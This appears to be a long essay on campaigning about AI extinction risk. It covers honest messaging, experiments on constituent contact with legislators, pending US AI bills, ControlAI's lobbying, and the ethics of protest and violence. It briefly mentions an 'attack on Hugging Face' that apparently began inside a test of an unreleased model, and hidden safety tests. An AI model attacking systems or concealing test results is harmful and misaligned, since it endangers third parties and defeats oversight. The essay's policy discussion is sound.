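> AI will kill us all within a few years. The companies know it and are building it anyway, and nobody in power will stop them. Share this before it's too late!

She then rings her representative's office and asks how many people have been in touch about AI. Suppose the answer is nine in the past month. Her second draft reads:

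> I'm worried that AI could wipe us out or permanently take control away from people by 2050. My best guess is about 10%, but it could be 2% or nearly 30%, and many experts' estimates are lower than mine. Companies are racing to build AI that beats people at almost everything, and in September one of Anthropic's safety researchers said the company had no plan yet for making such AI safe. Would you ring your representative this week and ask for independent safety tests of the most powerful models? It takes five minutes. Only nine people contacted my representative's office about AI last month, so they'll notice.

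Anna didn't believe her original claim that AI "will kill us all within a few years". The new version gives the event and the date she used for her estimate, and it uses "could". FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

**The uncertainty.** If the accountant admits that experts disagree, the result may be a few fewer phone calls. But somebody in the chat will look it up, and if she has hidden the low estimates, she will find it hard to get people to listen next time. Her wide range isn't a reason to wait, either. As MIRI points out, an engineer who is very unsure whether a bridge will hold shouldn't send traffic over it.

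Anyone who writes "The companies know it" is claiming to know what the people who work there think, and the claim is false of many of them. Anna replaces it with a short account of how the danger arises and an admission that was awkward for the employer of the person who made it. Readers can check the admission and decide how much it proves.

**The request.** Frightened people share things anyway, so "share this" would waste her one request. She asks for a phone call because it is a single act with a deadline, and the nine callers give people a truthful reason to think their own call will count. She also cuts "nobody in power will stop them" because it would make the call sound pointless. She writes "please ring" rather than "you might like to think about ringing" because of a trial with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, described in the paper "Tell don't ask". The trial reached more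 than 350,000 Facebook users and compared urgent instructions with polite invitations to local events, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026).

Anna considers sending each draft to half of the group to see which works better, but with twenty people in each half, she would learn very little. Even if the two drafts were equally good, a gap at least as large as four people ringing after one and eight after the other would turn up about 30% of the time. Instead, she shows the second draft to three colleagues and asks them to say in their own words what she is worried about and what she wants them to do.

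## Asking lawmakers for something

Anna's message asks forty colleagues to ring their representatives about independent safety tests, so she should ring hers too. Before she spends more than five minutes on politics, she wants to know whether calls, letters and meetings change how lawmakers vote, and which requests could become law.

### Do messages change votes?

Politicians who get many letters supporting a bill may vote for it more often, but that doesn't show that the letters worked. People may prefer writing to someone who already agrees with them, or a popular bill may attract both letters and votes. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to choose at random which politicians hear from the public.

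Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has twice tested whether contacting legislators changes their votes. In New Hampshire, supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces emailed some state legislators and not others. *Ask the expert* (Bergan 2023) estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviews this research, reports an average of only three emails per legislator. But each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, and emails from the same share of people in a congressional district would number about 760.

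*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the other experiment, which Bergan ran with Rick Cole. In 2011 Michigan was considering a bill to make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. Higher targets had no visible extra effect, although the study was too small to detect modest differences. The first few callers may therefore matter most, so Anna's call could count for more if hardly anyone else has rung about AI.

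Bergan led both experiments, which involved state legislatures and fairly obscure bills. He expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarising issues. AI might have counted as obscure in 2023, but it has since been a major issue in an election.

Politicians may respond to messages because they don't know what voters think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. They reported in 2011 that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. If so, a call should achieve least with a representative who already knows what the district thinks.

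### When experts and lobbyists ask

Professional lobbyists have done worse in experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and none found a significant effect.

The experiment closest to Anna's situation involved a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' bills in his spare time. He briefed 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in person. They co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was meant to cover, compared with 16.3% among legislators nobody briefed. A staff member of the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7%. Part of that gap arose because the staffer happened to get more popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the staffer's effect at about 4 percentage points.

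This is less discouraging for Anna than it looks, because who is asking seems to matter more than how much they know. The researchers assigned legislators to the veteran at random, so he could have been a constituent of only a few of them. Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan, which found some evidence that phone calls from constituents made legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill. Calls from the group's employee had no such effect.

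The other three experiments are weaker evidence. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators asking them to tweet support for education funding, but hardly any did, whether or not they got the lobbyist's research, and in the last experiment none did. The lobbyists also made contact only once or twice per issue, whereas people who lobby for a living say that lobbying works through long relationships. In another study that Camp and colleagues cite, lobbyists changed legislators' positions when they took a staff member out to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building.

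Donors get meetings more easily. For a paper published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had given money to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to randomly selected offices. Senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to turn up if they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not measure how lawmakers voted. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that contributions had no significant effect on policy outcomes, while contacts from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect.

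### What congressional staff say

The experiments on votes took place in state legislatures, so for the US Congress Anna has to rely mostly on what congressional staff say. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 90% of them say a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* puts the figure for personal emails at 88%, but only 19% of those staff said the emails had a lot of influence.

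These answers probably exaggerate how much offices listen to voters, since an aide who said otherwise would be admitting that the office does its job badly. Staff also ranked constituents' personal messages above lobbyists. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said the opposite, though they have their own reasons for saying so. Kalla and Broockman's result is a reason for caution, because it shows what offices did when they didn't know anyone was studying them.

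The staff's ranking of different kinds of contact is more useful than the percentages, because aides have less reason to exaggerate the influence of letters relative to phone calls.

| Contact | Anna's time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form letter | 1 to 3 minutes | Probably what most New Hampshire legislators received, but congressional staff rank it lowest |
| Personal letter or email | About an hour | Staff rank it above lobbyists |
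| Phone call | 5 minutes | Raised support by 11 to 12 points in Michigan; staff rank it slightly below letters and emails |
| Visit | Half a day | Staff rank it highest, but these experiments didn't test visits by constituents |
| Prepared briefing | A day or more | No effect when a citizen advocate gave it, some effect when a legislative staffer did |

A call or a visit is probably a better choice than a letter or email for anyone who can manage it, because it is harder to fake. If the emails in Bergan's 2009 New Hampshire study were mostly copies of one text, form letters can work, and Anna could send twenty in the time it takes to write one good letter. But Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* summarises later research by a political scientist who argues that messages have become so easy to send that legislators can no longer learn much from how many they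 get. AI has since made it even easier to write a letter that looks personal.

### How many messages it takes

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages would change the outcome of one vote. It estimates 17,000 for a state legislature like Michigan's, with a 90% range of 6,200 to 130,000, and 2.2 million for the US Congress, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million. The federal figure is a guess, made by scaling up the state figure by population and then doubling it because Congress gets more attention.

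Anna's earlier guesses gave her letter a 1-in-50,000 chance of deciding whether a bill passed (1/50 × 1/1,000). The post's estimate is 1 in 2.2 million, which is 44 times lower. If the bill would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, her letter averts 0.0045 microdooms instead of 0.2, or about 36 lives instead of 1,600. The 90% range is about 5 to 100 lives. The one percentage point is still pure guesswork, and the president could veto the bill.

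The comparison between state and federal politics depends less on such guesses. A message to a state legislature like Michigan's is about 130 times as likely to change an outcome as one to Congress. In California, a much bigger state, the post estimates that changing an outcome costs $3.1 million, including the value of volunteers' time, compared with $58 million in Congress. Its author thinks Californian AI rules matter at least a tenth as much as federal ones. If so, an hour spent on California achieves nearly twice as much as an hour spent on Congress. Lau and colleagues also think the states may move faster than Congress, since the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states.

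### Four bills a caller could name

The four main federal proposals face the same January deadline as Grassley's whistleblower bill. A caller in December can ask for a last-minute vote on a bill. From January, she has to find out whether someone has reintroduced it and under what number.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** (H.R. 9917) would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act covers any system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

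The Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the event that made the Act famous. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, but the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. In late November the Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year, and his colleagues had just elected him to the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy tried to pass a kill-switch bill quickly in September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, according to Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*.

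**The FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) is closer to what Anna asked her colleagues to request. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the bill would require audits of AI developers and let a new senior official license independent organisations to carry them out. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July.

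This bill is disputed because, as introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Companies like this because they would have one set of rules to follow. Opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later there was still no bill text to match it. Lieu was drafting a rival bill on testing and audits that would also leave states free to go further.

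**The superintelligence ban** comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists it as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, both in committee. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the government had a review process running. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risks, so the pause would cover systems well short of superintelligence. Offenders could get 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, a lower bar than ControlAI's definition.

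**The Thune–Klobuchar bill** is the hardest to ask for. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar first introduced an AI safety bill in 2023, and by September 2026 they were revising it with Ted Cruz. Klobuchar told reporters that developers would have to work with government experts to test their models for catastrophic dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The sponsors had not published the revised text by mid-September. Thune was Senate majority leader then but loses that position in January, so the bill will need Democratic leaders to schedule time for it.

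Anna is counting on inspectors, so audits suit her better than a ban. Someone who thinks only a ban would help should ask for one, even though it is less likely to pass soon.

### Getting past the president

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Wiblin, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

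So if every Democrat supports a bill, 4 Republican senators can get it to the president. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, about a quarter of the party's senators and 18% of its representatives. A constituent of an undecided Republican lawmaker can therefore ask for an unusually useful vote.

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. He encourages "self-policing" by the industry (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). But he had said earlier that he favoured kill switches, so he may be more likely to sign Lieu's bill than the others.

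Congress can do some things despite a hostile president. Wiblin suggests attaching measures to bills that the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Senators can also question or reject nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees can make company staff answer under oath. Wiblin would ask, for example, which models each company is training and whether any company has hidden an embarrassing safety test. Hearings don't make anyone safer on their own, but Congress can hold them without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature.

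House Democrats haven't settled which committee will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee, and some of the Democrats who will chair the existing committees are lobbying against one because they don't want to lose control of the issue. A caller whose representative sits on one of the existing committees can ask for a hearing now and check whether that committee will still be in charge of AI in March.

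### "We will lose the race to China"

A Republican office may well tell Anna what Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September, that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushes into regulating AI in an emergency session (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

He has a point about some laws. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a law makes each new model wait two months before the company can use it to develop the next. After three generations the lead could be gone, unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Anyone who asks for a pause or a long waiting period should be able to explain how China would come to accept one, or why a slower pace is worth the lost lead.

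Other measures would slow AI development little or not at all. Reporting an accident within 15 days doesn't delay the next model, and neither does having an off-switch unless someone uses it. Some safety measures would help the United States stay ahead. Wiblin thinks China may be able to steal American companies' trained models, and that Congress could require better security before the companies train more powerful ones. He also thinks both parties would support stricter controls on chip exports, which could strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty.

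Johnson's warning about haste is better than his warning about China. Laws written in a panic are often bad, and Wiblin expects another frightening incident to make Congress far more willing to act within days. Wiblin concludes that people should draft good bills now, while they have time to think. This is a good reply to an office that objects to rushing, because in December 2026 Anna is asking for an ordinary bill, not an emergency session.

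### Popular, but not urgent

Polls make AI regulation look almost certain. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also cites 67% who think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it is advancing too slowly. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Newsweek that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure deserves less weight because the group wants this result and hardly anybody objects to "safety".

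But a politician can safely ignore a view that most voters hold weakly. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in November. The exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues grouped AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions, and that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

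This gap between support and priority is the best reason to contact an office. A representative can learn from a poll that most of the district agrees with Anna, but he learns from a call that at least one person cares enough to ring, and perhaps to remember his answer at the next election. 80,000 Hours advises people who fear losing control of AI to say so directly, because otherwise the office may file the call under general complaints about AI.

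Petitions do this less well. By November 2025, more than 65,000 people had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open call for a ban (Privacy and Access Council of Canada, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025). Even if all of them had been Americans, there would have been only about 150 per House district, and a representative couldn't easily tell which signatures came from their district. Signing takes seconds, so a signature is also weak evidence of how much the signer cares. Petitions are more useful for finding people who might later phone or visit, and for local decisions, where the signers all live near the official they address.

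A politician's public statement is worth more than a voter's because opponents can quote it, journalists can ask about it, and voting the other way becomes embarrassing. That is why some campaigns ask lawmakers for a statement before they ask for a law.

The AI industry can buy lawmakers' attention, while voters have to get it in other ways. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times in September, said the industry's political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections. It also said the groups had mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out, so the money may have won few seats. It could still buy goodwill and meetings, which donors got in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. Companies also lobby directly. OpenAI and others publicly welcome sensible rules but have at times privately warned against rules they find too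 burdensome.

### ControlAI in Britain and Canada

ControlAI has tested on a large scale whether ordinary lobbying works for extinction risk. Its staff request meetings with politicians, explain the danger and ask them to support a public statement.

The British campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 2026 it had 125 supporters, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

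About three ControlAI advisers held more than 160 meetings with politicians. Of those who weren't already supporters, 48.5% signed after meeting them. Even if that rate applied to all 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other supporters signed without a briefing, either by email or before their meeting began.

The public helped a little. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and the post credits these emails alone with 5 to 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* says its contact tool takes one to three minutes. At two minutes each, the emails took about 330 hours, or 33 to 67 hours per supporter. Three advisers working full time for 16 months spent roughly 60 hours per supporter. If the post's estimate is right, the emails took about as much time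 per supporter as the briefings, and nobody had to pay the senders.

The Canadian campaign asks politicians to support an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. This goes further than the statement British politicians sign, which says that superintelligent AI would compromise security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. One of the organisers reports that ControlAI has held more than 200 briefings with over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and that over 40 parliamentarians now support the Canadian statement. ControlAI's own, slightly earlier count is more than 120 lawmakers briefed in just over nine months.

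On the organiser's figures:

- ControlAI has briefed about 30% of Canada's 448 members of Parliament and senators (135 ÷ 448).
- There is one supporter for every 3.4 lawmakers it has briefed, or 30%.
- It took about five briefings to gain each supporter (200 ÷ 40).

The rate may be lower than in Britain because politicians are warier of a ban than of regulation, but the two countries differ in many other ways. It's also unclear what counts as one supporter. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs in his party, the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025. If the total of 40 includes all of them, more than half the supporters came from one party's decision, and the rate at which MPs were persuaded individually is much lower.

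The biggest gap in the evidence from both countries is the lack of a comparison group. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI may already be worried, and Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack have alarmed politicians nobody had briefed. Other groups were also meeting politicians, and *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* describes dozens of meetings between one of them and Canadian politicians and officials. ControlAI could measure its effect cheaply by listing 100 lawmakers it hasn't met, inviting a random 50 to meetings first, and comparing the two halves after six months.

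The results so far also fall well short of a law. ControlAI has testified to four Canadian parliamentary committees. In Britain, the House of Lords has held two debates, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons hadn't considered the amendment by May. Even a successful campaign in Canada might change little by itself. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who thinks "nothing would happen" if the prime minister called for a pause. The adviser suggested a coalition of middle-sized countries, which is close to what ControlAI wants Canada to organise.

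The post compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained about 94. The most instructive comparison is with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy to sign. Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law in 2008. The Big Ask had many more staff than ControlAI, more than a hundred allied organisations, and a public that already accepted the problem. ControlAI has collected names faster, but nobody knows yet whether they will lead to a law.

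It also competes with AI companies and their allies. According to the post, they had at least 530 meetings with British ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers write most laws, and ControlAI mainly meets backbenchers, who can only press ministers to act.

### Anna makes her request

Suppose Anna's representative is a Republican who has said nothing about AI. She looks up which committees he sits on and whether he has co-sponsored any of the bills. Congress publishes both online. He can't vote yet on a bill that is still in a committee he doesn't sit on, but he can co-sponsor it, and a Republican co-sponsor helps the bill's sponsors more than another Democratic one.

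5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* offers a ready-made script in which the caller picks one to three requests from a list that includes the kill switch, the ban and the environmental impact of data centres. Anna picks one request and writes her own script:

> My name is Anna. I live in the district and I'm an accountant at the hospital. I'm afraid that people could permanently lose control of AI. I'd like the congressman to co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act if it comes back in January, provided states can keep stricter laws. It would bring in independent audits of the big AI companies. I work with audits, and I wouldn't trust a hospital that only checked its own books. Could someone write and tell me where he stands?

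She gives her full street address because 5 Calls warns that an office may not count a voicemail without one. In her follow-up email, she cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Bergan and two colleagues asked local politicians to judge an imaginary constituent from a letter about the minimum wage. They thought less of the writer if they disagreed with the letter, but they rated the writer's understanding higher if the letter cited a study. Claiming to have read a lot about the subject helped less.

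Then she asks for a meeting at the district office and invites two of the accountants who share her representative. She isn't a donor, so she expects to meet a junior aide. That may not hurt her much, because the veterans' experiment suggests that legislators trust information more when it comes from staff. If she convinces the aide, he can make the case to his boss more persuasively than she could.

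A reader of *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* warns against arriving with talking points and ignoring the limits lawmakers work under. So Anna asks what would make it easier for the congressman to support audits. If the aide says that local businesses are worried about paperwork, she can point out that the bill bases its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, and offer to find out the exact threshold. If he raises China, she can ask which part of an audit would slow a company down.

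She sends a thank-you note the next day that states the request in one sentence, and calls again when somebody reintroduces the bill. 80,000 Hours suggests sending a reminder about every six months after that, including anything that has changed since.

Afterwards she writes down the date, whom she spoke to, what she asked for and what they said. She counts a public statement, a co-sponsorship or a vote as a result, although she can't know whether she caused it, but she doesn't count a polite letter thanking her for her views. She also asks again how many people have been in touch about AI, because a rise from nine to thirty would show that more constituents are raising the issue, even if the congressman hasn't changed his position. She has scheduled a review for 1 March. If the office has sent only form replies by then, she'll take the same request to her state legislator, who has far fewer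 constituents and may never have heard from one about AI.

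## Protest, civil disobedience and the case against violence

If the congressman's office keeps sending Anna form replies, she can make her request in public instead. Several groups protest against AI development, and they disagree about whether protesters should break the law.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group wants to halt the most advanced AI development and allows only lawful protest. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 inspired the group's name. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She says it vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message.

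Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter found PauseAI's rule too strict and wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore expelled them, and in 2024 they started Stop AI. Morgan (2026) describes its members blocking office building entrances and chaining doors shut. The group wants a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on AI that only matches people at most intellectual tasks.

Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, founded Stop the AI Race, which holds rallies outside the companies' offices. Its November 2026 rally called for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence.

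The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. People who practise it accept arrest, partly to show that they are sincere. Rawls thought they should normally try ordinary political appeals first. By that standard, it is too early for Anna to block a door, because hardly anyone in her district has phoned the congressman. Stop AI could reply that there's no time to wait for every ordinary appeal to fail. That reply is more persuasive from somebody who expects a catastrophe by 2030 than from Anna, who puts the chance of one by 2050 at 10%.

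People who commit civil disobedience also risk jail and prosecution. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI, and in early 2026 he and another protester were still awaiting trial for earlier protests there. Stop AI looked forward to the trial as a chance to tell a jury about the danger of extinction. It had an investigator serve Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But American judges rarely let protesters argue that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm, so the jury may hear very little about extinction.

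A group that recruits people for confrontation also has to restrain them. In November 2025 Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, was moving the group away from talking only about extinction, because he thought people shut down when they got too scared. Kirchner apparently objected. According to Goldman, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Callers then told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been non-violent.

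### Small crowds and two hunger strikes

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London to the offices of Google and Meta, and asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Yeni Şafak reports that hundreds marched there again in November. In San Francisco, a Stop the AI Race rally in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. About 150 came to the next big rally there, outside OpenAI on 14 November, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that day.

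Protest crowds barely grew in a year that included the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and an election in which AI mattered. A student at the San Francisco rally told a reporter that the movement might sound like a whisper, but stopping would leave silence.

Some protesters have tried to make up for small numbers with personal sacrifice. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Within days Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Journalists covered both strikes, but Morgan reports that neither company responded.

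A hunger strike puts most pressure on someone who is responsible for the striker, such as a prison governor. A company isn't responsible for a protester outside its office and can wait for them to go home. The strikes attracted press coverage, and Trazzi later organised much larger protests. But a month without food can cause lasting harm or death, and the hope that a company will negotiate doesn't justify that risk.

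### Rain and the Tea Party

Researchers can't randomly assign protests the way Bergan assigned phone calls to legislators, so they look for something that changes the size of a protest and has no other connection with politics. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues (2013) used rain to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places that had been equally likely to get rain that day.

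More people came where it stayed dry, and the local movement was stronger afterwards. In the 2010 elections Republicans won more votes in those places, well over one extra vote for each extra protester. Members of Congress whose districts had held large rallies also voted more conservatively.

This is good evidence that protests can cause change as well as reflect it. It is weaker than the number of rallies suggests, because rain falls on whole regions at once, so nearby rallies aren't independent tests. Unlike the Tea Party, AI protesters also have no major party to vote for. The rallies seem to have had a lasting effect partly because people who met there kept organising. If that's right, Anna might achieve more by swapping phone numbers with five people from her district than by adding one more person to a crowd of 150.

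### The 3.5% figure

Protesters often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied hundreds of campaigns since 1900 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. In 2013 Chenoweth reported that no campaign had failed once its peak participation reached 3.5% of the population.

AI protests are nowhere near that. A walkout on 20 October 2026 had rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally, and the table assumes that every other rally was as big.

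| Protest | People | 3.5% of the country | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, February 2026 | 300 | 2.4 million | 8,000 times |
| American walkout, October 2026 | 1,200 (assumed) | 12 million | 10,000 times |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | 150 | 12 million | 80,000 times |

Chenoweth has since warned against treating the figure as a law. It describes past campaigns whose organisers weren't aiming for it, and a movement that turns out as many people without the same organisation behind them may not get the same result. By 2020 Chenoweth had found two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain. Few campaigns got that many people out, and most successful ones won with fewer.

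The figure also comes from struggles to bring down governments. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials to obey them, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a huge crowd that may include their relatives. Anna wants Congress to pass a law that most voters already favour, and her difficulty is that they don't care about it enough. The Tea Party changed votes in Congress with between 440,000 and 810,000 people on its first big day, at most 0.3% of the population.

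The climate group Extinction Rebellion based its early strategy partly on the 3.5% figure. The researcher Kyle Matthews objected in 2020 that evidence about toppling autocrats is a poor guide to changing policy in a democracy. It is an even poorer guide for AI, because a country that bans superintelligence is still in danger if another country builds it.

Part of Chenoweth's account may apply to AI companies, because they depend on a few thousand researchers much as a dictator depends on his officers. Many of the companies' employees signed the July 2026 letter. A small protest that these researchers walk past every morning could have more influence than its size suggests, although nobody has measured whether it does.

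### Do confrontational groups help or hurt?

A movement's most confrontational group can help or harm its moderate groups. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Stop AI, for example, might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or might discredit everyone who worries about AI.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protesters from several movements. People supported a movement less if its protesters blocked roads or damaged property, because they found it harder to identify with the protesters.

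In two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a moderate animal-rights or climate group won more support when participants also read about a group that used extreme tactics. The moderate group was described the same way in every version, but it seemed less radical beside the other one. Extreme demands didn't have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But overall support for Friends of the Earth rose only from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the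 disruption. Two of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which aims to help such movements.

These results are compatible. Blocking a door probably makes people dislike the protesters who do it, but it may slightly help a separate group that protests without blocking anything, provided the public can tell the two groups apart. Few people would confuse Just Stop Oil with Friends of the Earth, but PauseAI and Stop AI are easier to confuse because they have similar names, similar demands and some of the same early members.

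Violence carries a much greater risk. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in places near peaceful protests. Peaceful protest drew the most sympathetic coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked about crime and riots instead of civil rights. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9% and probably decided that year's election.

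Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019), however, found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. Both studies concern mass unrest over grievances that millions of people shared, so neither is an exact guide to how the public would respond to a single attack by someone worried about AI.

### Marching with opponents of data centres

Organisers could raise turnout by inviting people with other complaints. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, and voters passed dozens of local restrictions in November. The October walkout was an attempt to do this. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. At OpenAI's office, an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke to a crowd carrying signs such as "Water For People,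 Not Data Centers".

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement should do much more to reach the general public. For years people in AI safety preferred private meetings and long technical blog posts, which left lobbyists and populists to speak to everyone else. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First said that people's worries about jobs and other present harms don't mean "they don't believe in Skynet".

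The new allies' demands could replace the original one. Suppose 1,000 people march, 850 of them over electricity bills. If the company builds its own power station, those 850 have what they wanted, but the 150 who wanted a treaty are no closer to getting one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that keeping a data centre out of one state may hold down electricity prices there but won't stop superintelligence, because the company can build elsewhere. He told people proposing a national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country would be just as deadly. They later added to their proposal restrictions on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his remark may have helped.

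Judging by his story, a reasonable test for an alliance is whether the partners can agree on a demand that serves both. With a public register of large data centres, a town could see how much water and power each one uses, and inspectors would know where the chips are. Anna could campaign for that with a neighbour who has never thought about extinction, provided she says why she wants it. If the only demand they share is to move the building to the next county, she can decline to join and spend her time on something else.

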